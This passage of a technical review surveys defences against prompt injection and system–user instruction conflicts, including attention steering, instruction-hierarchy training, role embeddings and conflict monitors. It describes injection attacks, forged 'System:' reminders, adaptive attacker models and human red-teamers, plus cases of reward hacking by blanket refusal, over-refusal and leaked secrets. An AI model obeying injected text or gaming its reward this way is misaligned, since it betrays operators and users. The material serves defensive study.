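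The learned gates shift most heads' attention away from untrusted text, but they shift a minority's towards it. To test what the minority does, the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and report any injections it found. It reported 11.0% of the injections without gates, 28.2% with only the minority's gates active, and 3.1% with all the gates active. The full defence thus makes the model less likely to warn the user about an attack.

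Shilov and colleagues also used Ye and colleagues' role probes on gpt-oss-20b with gates. The probe classified tool outputs more strongly as tool text, and injected commands had lower Userness, the probe's measure of how much text resembles a user message. Changing attention also changed the apparent role, which suggests that attention and role confusion are linked. However, the gates treat tool text differently, and the researchers trained the probe on the gated model, so the probe could be detecting a mark the gates leave rather than a better understanding of the text.

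By default, the gates don't help when a user contradicts the system prompt, because the user's messages and the system prompt are both in the trusted channel. For the same reason, they don't counter dilution in an ordinary conversation.

### Repeating the instruction in the text

An operator using a closed model can't change its attention, but can repeat the instruction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with moderate or severe ADHD talking to a friend about school. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's behaviour on the 18 items of a clinical questionnaire.

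Repeating the whole persona prompt reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35% to 38% compared with no reminder. A two-sentence reminder to stick to the persona reduced it by 22% to 27%. Giving the reminders at fixed times rather than only when the ratings had drifted made no clear difference.

The most effective reminder reduced drift by 87%. It was a custom message in which another model named the behaviours that had become too strong or too weak. But that model was given the recent ratings on each questionnaire item, and the researchers measured drift with the same questionnaire, so some of the reminder's advantage may come from targeting those items directly.

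The study didn't record attention, but a rough calculation shows how repetition could affect it. If attention is uniform, a 200-token persona prompt in a 4,000-token context receives 5% of it. A second copy raises the combined share to 9.5%, while adding a bias of ln 4 to the attention scores of a single copy would raise its share to 17%. Real heads may favour the second copy because it is more recent. A two-sentence reminder adds almost no share, so its effect must come mostly from its content or from making the model attend more to the original prompt.

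In Venkateswaran and Contractor's conversations, repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the fall in accuracy from about 20% to about 5%. SpotLight also raised accuracy above that of the unsteered model when the instructions were given only once, and combining the two methods raised it further.

Repetition works less well when another instruction conflicts with the system prompt. Zeng and colleagues found that adding their emphatic sentence to the system prompt barely changed which attention heads favoured the user's instruction, which fits the small improvement in the model's behaviour.

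Leins and colleagues delivered their reminders as user messages that began with "System:". An attacker can type the same word, so a model that obeys such reminders may also obey forged ones.

### Deciding which text to trust

Every steering method assumes that the boundary between trusted and untrusted text is already known. The chat template provides part of this boundary by marking each message's role, but it doesn't separate an instruction from other text in the same message. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another language model rewrite the IFEval prompts so that the instructions formed a separate list. Zeng and colleagues usually located the conflicting phrases by matching known text, which works on a benchmark with standard wording but would be harder with real messages.

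Zeng and colleagues also tried a version that needs no such search, which boosts the whole system message and weakens the whole user message. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked almost as well on most of the Control Illusion tests, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU from 66.1% to 57.6%. The user message contains the question, so weakening it makes the question harder to answer. A gentler setting lowered MMLU accuracy by only 1.9 points, but the model followed the system prompt in 60.6% of conflicts, compared with 82.9% at the default setting.

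Steering can lower scores even when the system and user messages agree. In that case, V-Steer lowered the average IHEval score only slightly, from 55.6 to 53.6, but it lowered the score on a test of resistance to hijacking from 66.2 to 57.6.

Labels based on a text's source can also be too crude. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, the same email is data for one request and an instruction for another. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the instructions on its website, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that strict separation doesn't suit such tasks. The lost tasks on AgentDyn may have a similar cause, although the benchmark scores alone aren't enough evidence to confirm this.

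This defence can help an attacker if it labels untrusted text as trusted. If a company's software copies part of a customer's email into the system prompt, an injection in that email gets the same boost as the company's own rules. Zeng and colleagues showed how easily the effect reverses by giving models conflicting demands from people of different status, such as a chief executive and an intern. When V-Steer boosted the lower-status demand and weakened the higher-status one, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the higher-status side fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of boosting adversarial text to future work.

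## What attention findings say about the instruction hierarchy

Steering changes a model's attention each time the model runs, while hierarchy training changes the model's weights to teach it to rank instructions by source. The training usually rewards the right reply and sets no target for attention, so obedience can improve a great deal with hardly any change in the system prompt's share of attention.

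### Training on instructions that agree and conflict

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced a way to train models to prioritize instructions by their source. They argued that prompt injections worked because models often gave a developer's instructions and text from untrusted sources the same priority, like an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

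"The Instruction Hierarchy" divides lower-priority instructions into two kinds. Aligned instructions fit the higher-priority ones, and the model should follow them. For example, if the system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned. Misaligned instructions conflict with the system prompt or fall outside its purpose, such as a demand to buy a car for $1 or a question about the Navier–Stokes equation. The model should ignore these if it can still do its task, and refuse if it can't.

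To make aligned examples, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and put the parts in messages with different priorities. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned examples, they trained it to answer as if the lower-priority instruction were absent. In one example, the system prompt asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an order to become a greeting bot and output only "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is "are, output", two verbs from that order.

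The researchers generated training answers by giving a model an extra system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the injection still worked, then trained the final model to give the same answers without the extra message. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it when it confused the target model.

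Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the hierarchy improved its robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% against attacks left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections in the output of tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without any training, was much less effective. The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

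Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as misaligned. This simplifies a case that matters for software agents, since a user may want an assistant to act on a request in an email.

### A learned tendency

Hierarchy training makes the right replies more probable on the training examples, and the model's behaviour in a new conflict between instructions depends on how well that learning generalizes. Untrusted text still passes through the same layers as the system prompt and can affect the reply. The training adds no barrier like the one an operating system uses to stop a program from reading protected memory, whatever the program contains. Wallace and colleagues expected their own models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

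The rule that a model has to learn can be exact even though the learning isn't. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it with sets of acceptable replies. B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, going down from system to developer, user and tool:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system prompt allows only English. If the user asks for fewer than 50 words, the two sets of allowed replies overlap, and the model should write a short reply in English. If the user asks for French, the sets don't overlap, and the request has no effect. If the user asked for a short reply in French, the formula, read literally, would discard the word limit too, so a model still has to judge which part of a message conflicts with the system prompt.

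Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule by reinforcement learning. The tasks were simple, such as writing valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret, and a short Python program graded each reply. An attacker model without safety guardrails wrote the conflicting message. It tested the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the grade, up to a fixed number of tries, so the attacks became harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improved.

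The table gives the results as fractions. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After hierarchy training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (injections and conflicts) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

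The perfect score on the internal injection test comes from a fixed set of attacks, and people who could revise their attacks did better. Guo and colleagues paid 127 workers to break the rules in the training tasks, with a bounty for each success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, after an average of 52 attempts per task. When a second copy of the model checked each reply, they still succeeded on 7.1%. An attacker model trained against the finished GPT-5-Mini also succeeded more often as its training continued.

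A model can also earn its reward in the wrong way, for example by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures. A model trained without these examples had higher average robustness (0.957 compared with 0.941), so a test of attacks alone would have favoured it, but its score for avoiding needless refusals was much lower (0.831 compared with 0.950).

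Repeating the higher-priority instruction after the attack should counter dilution by raising the instruction's share of attention. In one of the researchers' comparisons, this made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. For the trained model, safeguards of this kind added little robustness and reduced ability more. Training may have already fixed the failures that a reminder can fix, but the researchers didn't measure attention.

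### Tests of system–user conflict

Unsteered models usually ignored the system prompt on Control Illusion, but models differ widely on other tests. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as JSON versus plain prose. Every model satisfied at least 94% of the demands when there was no conflict. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

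To test whether the system role itself made a difference, the researchers also put both demands in the user's message and compared how often each model followed the first demand there and in the system prompt. Gemma 4 31B followed it more often in the system prompt, by 45 percentage points, as did gpt-oss-20b, by 20 points, so these models did treat the system role as a sign of authority. The difference was close to zero for Gemma 3 27B, whose template has no separate system role. Llama 3.1 8B followed the demand less often in the system prompt, by 29 points.

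Dilution can't easily explain these differences. The first demand is about equally far from the reply in both arrangements, so it should lose about the same amount of attention. The arrangements differ in the role marker, and Llama 3.1 8B obeyed a demand less often when the marker gave that demand more authority.

Yet a linear probe on Llama's internal state at the last input token predicted, with 97% accuracy on a balanced sample, which of two conflicting messages the model would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the two messages reached 80%, so the probe picked up more than the difficulty of each conflict.

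Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to use this signal to change Llama's behaviour on four of the conflicts. They averaged the directions of four probes, one for each conflict, and added the result to the model's vectors at layer 12. Among replies that weren't garbled or repetitive, obedience to the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%. A measurement can therefore predict a failure very well but be a poor guide to repairing it. The same caution applies to attention heads chosen because they separate clean from attacked inputs.

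Format and style rules are easy to check but may not represent real conflicts. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), produced for the security company HiddenLayer, tested a wider range of rules, including ones about facts, secrets and tool use. Across 32 model configurations, overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Average compliance was 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt, but 69.6% when text in a tool's output challenged the user's task. Configurations that did well on the first kind of conflict didn't always do well on the second.

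Products may also need more levels of authority than these tests use. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training for five levels and reports that earlier published methods stopped at three or four. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) lists a benchmark with up to 12 levels.

### HIPO's small change in attention

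Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, measured attention as well as behaviour. Their method treats obedience to the system prompt as a condition that the model must meet before it tries to please the user. In training, DeepSeek-V3.2 gives each reply two scores from 0 to 1. One measures how well the reply follows the system prompt, ignoring the user's request, and the other measures how well it serves the user, ignoring the system prompt. The goal is

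maximise the average user score, subject to an average system score of at least τ

Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.7. The method compares several replies to the same prompt and computes how far each one's scores lie above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. It then combines the two results as A(user) + λ·A(system) and makes replies with a high total more likely. The weight λ changes during training:

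new λ = max(0, λ − η · (average system score − τ))

Suppose λ is 1 and the step size η is 0.5. If the average system score is 0.6, λ rises to 1.05, and the system prompt gets more weight in the next step. If the score is 0.8, λ falls to 0.95, and the user's request gets relatively more weight.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on prompts where the system and user instructions conflict. FocalLoRA fine-tunes selected attention heads to attend more to the system prompt.

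| Method | System score | User score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Split-softmax | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| FocalLoRA | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Reward for the system score only | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Reward for the user score only | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.47 |

HIPO improved both scores, while rewarding only one lowered the other. But HIPO's condition applies to an average, so a score of 0.70 can include replies that break the system prompt completely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that highly adversarial inputs may need further controls.

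Chen and colleagues compared attention in the original Qwen3-1.7B and the HIPO version on 200 test prompts, at the last token before the reply. In each layer, they used the heads that attended furthest back. The system prompt's share of attention rose from 82.2% to 82.7%, and the user prompt's fell from 9.9% to 9.5%. They report that the shift was consistent enough to be statistically significant, but it is tiny compared with the change in behaviour.

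The first token may account for much of the 82%. Heads that attend far back probably include those that use the first token as an attention sink, and 64% of the weight fell on the earliest fifth of the prompt. Even if the sink accounted for 60 of the 82 percentage points in both models, the share of attention on the rest of the system prompt would have risen only from 22.2% to 22.7%.

Chen and colleagues warn that attention weights "do not constitute strict causal proofs". They also report attention only for the original model and HIPO, with no control, so fine-tuning of any kind might have moved it by half a point. Even if HIPO caused the shift, the model may obey better because of other changes, such as in the values that the attention heads carry or in later processing.

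Split-softmax and FocalLoRA, the two methods that act on attention directly, hardly changed the system score and lowered the user score. V-Steer and InstABoost did much better on short, explicit instructions, so giving a rule extra influence may help most when the rule is simple and less when the model has to work out how to serve the user within it. The difference could also come from each method's settings.

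### Where reasoning models go wrong

Because a disobedient reply doesn't show why the model disobeyed, Kariyappa and Suh examined the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They checked whether the reasoning included the relevant instructions, whether it ranked them correctly, and whether the reply followed the reasoning's conclusion. They classified each failure as an identification, resolution or realisation failure, according to which of these steps went wrong first.

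They took conflicts from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between the system prompt and the user's conflicting message. For each length, there were 541 conflicts about rules such as word counts and 1,860 about safety, such as attempts to extract a secret. Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew, but the kind of failure varied:

- In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most rule-following failures in short conversations came from ranking the instructions wrongly. In longer ones, the model increasingly failed to mention the relevant instruction at all.
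- Gemma 4 31B shifted towards identification failures too, but it failed much less often.
- On safety conflicts, Qwen mostly ranked the instructions wrongly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right conclusion and then broke it in the reply.

In one realisation failure, a user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the reply must not contain the secret access code, but then included the access code in the pseudocode.

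The growth in identification failures is consistent with attention dilution, but Kariyappa and Suh didn't measure attention. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what happens inside it, so an instruction the reasoning omits may still have affected the reply.

Another of their experiments suggests that a rule often remains available to a model even as the model follows it less. The system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user then asked it to rewrite its last reply in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. But when asked in a new message whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly however many exchanges had been inserted.

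Attention offers a possible explanation. A head's scores depend on the query as well as the keys, so the English rule can receive a large weight when the model is asked about conflicts, even if it received a small one when the user asked for French. In that case, the rule's low share of attention would reflect the model's task at the time, and a prompt that required finding the rule would raise that share again.

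### Repairs based on checking for conflicts

Kariyappa and Suh designed two fixes based on this result. While the model writes its reply, an input monitor prompts the same model to check whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If it does, the system discards the reply, adds a warning that describes the conflict, and generates a new one. An output monitor checks the completed draft against the instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

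The output monitor was the more effective fix in long rule-following conversations, reducing failures by 81% to 99% in Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In a test on Gemma, it increased typical response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor. A fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy also helped considerably on these tasks, but sometimes made Claude handle safety conflicts worse.

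The monitors helped less when attackers revised their messages. Against these attacks, the input monitor cut successes by 56% for Gemma and 45% for GPT-5.3, and the output monitor cut them by 49% and 30%, respectively. In almost all the attacks that still beat the input monitor, the monitor had flagged the conflict but the model failed anyway, much as Qwen3-8B followed injections it had identified. The output monitor more often missed the violation and accepted the draft.

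The monitors also raised false alarms. On rule-following requests that fitted the system prompt, the input monitor issued warnings in 0.2% of cases with Gemma, 2.4% with GPT-5.3 and 12.2% with Claude.

AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded against the unprotected models in 3.69% of cases for Gemma, 0.53% for GPT-5.3 and none for Claude. With the input monitor, none succeeded against any model. As with OpenAI's internal test, these low rates don't measure how well the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

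### Marking the source of every token

Role-marking embeddings mark every token with its source, not just where a message begins and ends. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) learns one vector for each role and adds it to the vector of every token with that role. The word "delete" then enters the first layer with a different vector depending on whether the user wrote it or it came from a web page.

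A simplified calculation shows how this could affect attention. Let e be a token's ordinary vector, r its role vector and W the matrix that produces keys. If we ignore normalisation and the encoding of positions, the token's score in the first layer is

s = q·(We) / √d + q·(Wr) / √d

The second term is the same for every token with that role, so for a given query it works like the score biases used in steering. If it is −2.3 for tool text, that text's contribution to the softmax sum shrinks to a tenth. But training determines the term's size and sign. The role vector can also change the query and the values, so a model may use it without changing its attention much.

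Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* that ISE is too crude because it shifts every token of a role in the same way. Their method, CAHL, keeps ISE's role vector and adds a second one that depends on context. A small attention layer first summarises each segment from that segment alone, so an injection in the data can't alter the summary of the instruction. Another layer then relates the summaries to one another. A learned factor controls how much of the result goes into each token's vector.

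Ma and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with special delimiters, with ISE and with CAHL. They tested four kinds of injection that told the model to print "Hacked". The table gives the success rates in per cent and a score for ordinary answers.

| Training data | Method | Average attack success | Worst attack | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | Delimiters | 50.7 | 99.0 | 84.2 |
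| No attacks | ISE | 33.4 | 61.5 | 78.6 |
| No attacks | CAHL | 26.3 | 38.0 | 83.6 |
| With attacks | Delimiters | 15.4 | 54.8 | 83.3 |
| With attacks | ISE | 3.1 | 8.7 | 79.2 |
| With attacks | CAHL | 1.7 | 2.4 | 83.8 |

The most damaging attack used a fake answer to make the original task look finished. Both ISE and CAHL embeddings helped against it, but only ISE reduced quality. Adding attacks to the training data also helped a lot. A model may have information about where each token came from and still need examples to learn how to use it.

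Without attack examples in training, the methods did less well in longer conversations with tools. Ma and colleagues tested this by disguising the injection as a follow-up request from a user satisfied with the first result. The attack succeeded in 56.7% of cases with delimiters, 57.5% with ISE and 44.9% with CAHL. Training on attacks lowered these rates to 4.3%, 3.2% and 1.3%.

These experiments test only part of the hierarchy. Ma and colleagues put the system prompt and the user's request at the same level, so the results show how well a model separates instructions from data, but not whether the system prompt would prevail over the user. Researchers have also defeated fine-tuned defences with attacks that directly target the model's attention.

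### An email assistant barred from sharing project details

In Kariyappa and Suh's email example, the system prompt bans sharing project details, and the user asks the assistant to answer new emails. An outsider has asked for the release date, which the ban covers. The assistant should reply politely without giving the date. It could fail for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

The rule may have lost too much attention. If it takes up 20 tokens and the assistant has read 20,000 tokens of email, uniform attention would give the rule about 0.1% of the weight. The assistant might then give the date without mentioning the rule in its reasoning. Sensible remedies would include repeating the rule just before the assistant writes, using an input monitor, or, for an open-weight model, steering attention. If the assistant still gives the date once the rule is getting enough attention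 again, lost attention isn't the cause.

The assistant may instead take the email for a command from someone with authority. Suppose the outsider adds that the company has approved the release of the full project plan and asks the assistant to attach it. Role-marking embeddings, learned gates and training on injected tool outputs fit this problem best. They can't simply make the assistant disregard the email, because the user asked for a reply to it. They have to let the email determine what the reply is about without letting the assistant treat it as permission to break the system prompt.

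In a third case, the assistant notices the conflict but resolves it wrongly. It might reason that although the rule forbids giving the date, the user asked for every email to be answered, and the user's request comes first. More attention to the rule is unlikely to help much, because the assistant has already considered it. Hierarchy training on similar conflicts is a better remedy, and a warning that specifies which instruction takes priority may also work.

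Sometimes the assistant reasons correctly and reveals the date anyway, for example by writing that it can't confirm the release on 12 May. An output monitor could catch this because it reads the draft, but an input monitor would detect nothing new.

### Limits outside the model

These remedies make a leak less likely, but none rules it out. The outsider can keep sending emails, and the workers who attacked OpenAI's trained model broke about one task in nine after dozens of attempts. If one leak would do serious harm, the company needs limits that hold even when the model follows the wrong instruction.

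Software around the model can provide safeguards. The company could let the assistant draft replies to outside addresses but require a person's approval to send them; Wallace and colleagues also suggest asking users to approve certain actions. Or the company could deny the assistant access to the project files while it handles outside mail. The assistant then couldn't get the release date from those files, though it might still find the date in another email.

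McCauley and colleagues found that when users contradicted the system prompt, models were worst at obeying restrictions on which tools they could call. This supports enforcing those restrictions in software, because a program that checks each call before it runs doesn't depend on the model's attention or on how it ranks instructions.

Permissions can't control everything the assistant writes. Several models in the same benchmark resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than injected instructions to change the language or the facts of a reply. If the user had asked only for a summary, an instruction hidden in an email could make the assistant misreport a deadline without any forbidden tool call. The user would have to check important details against the original email.
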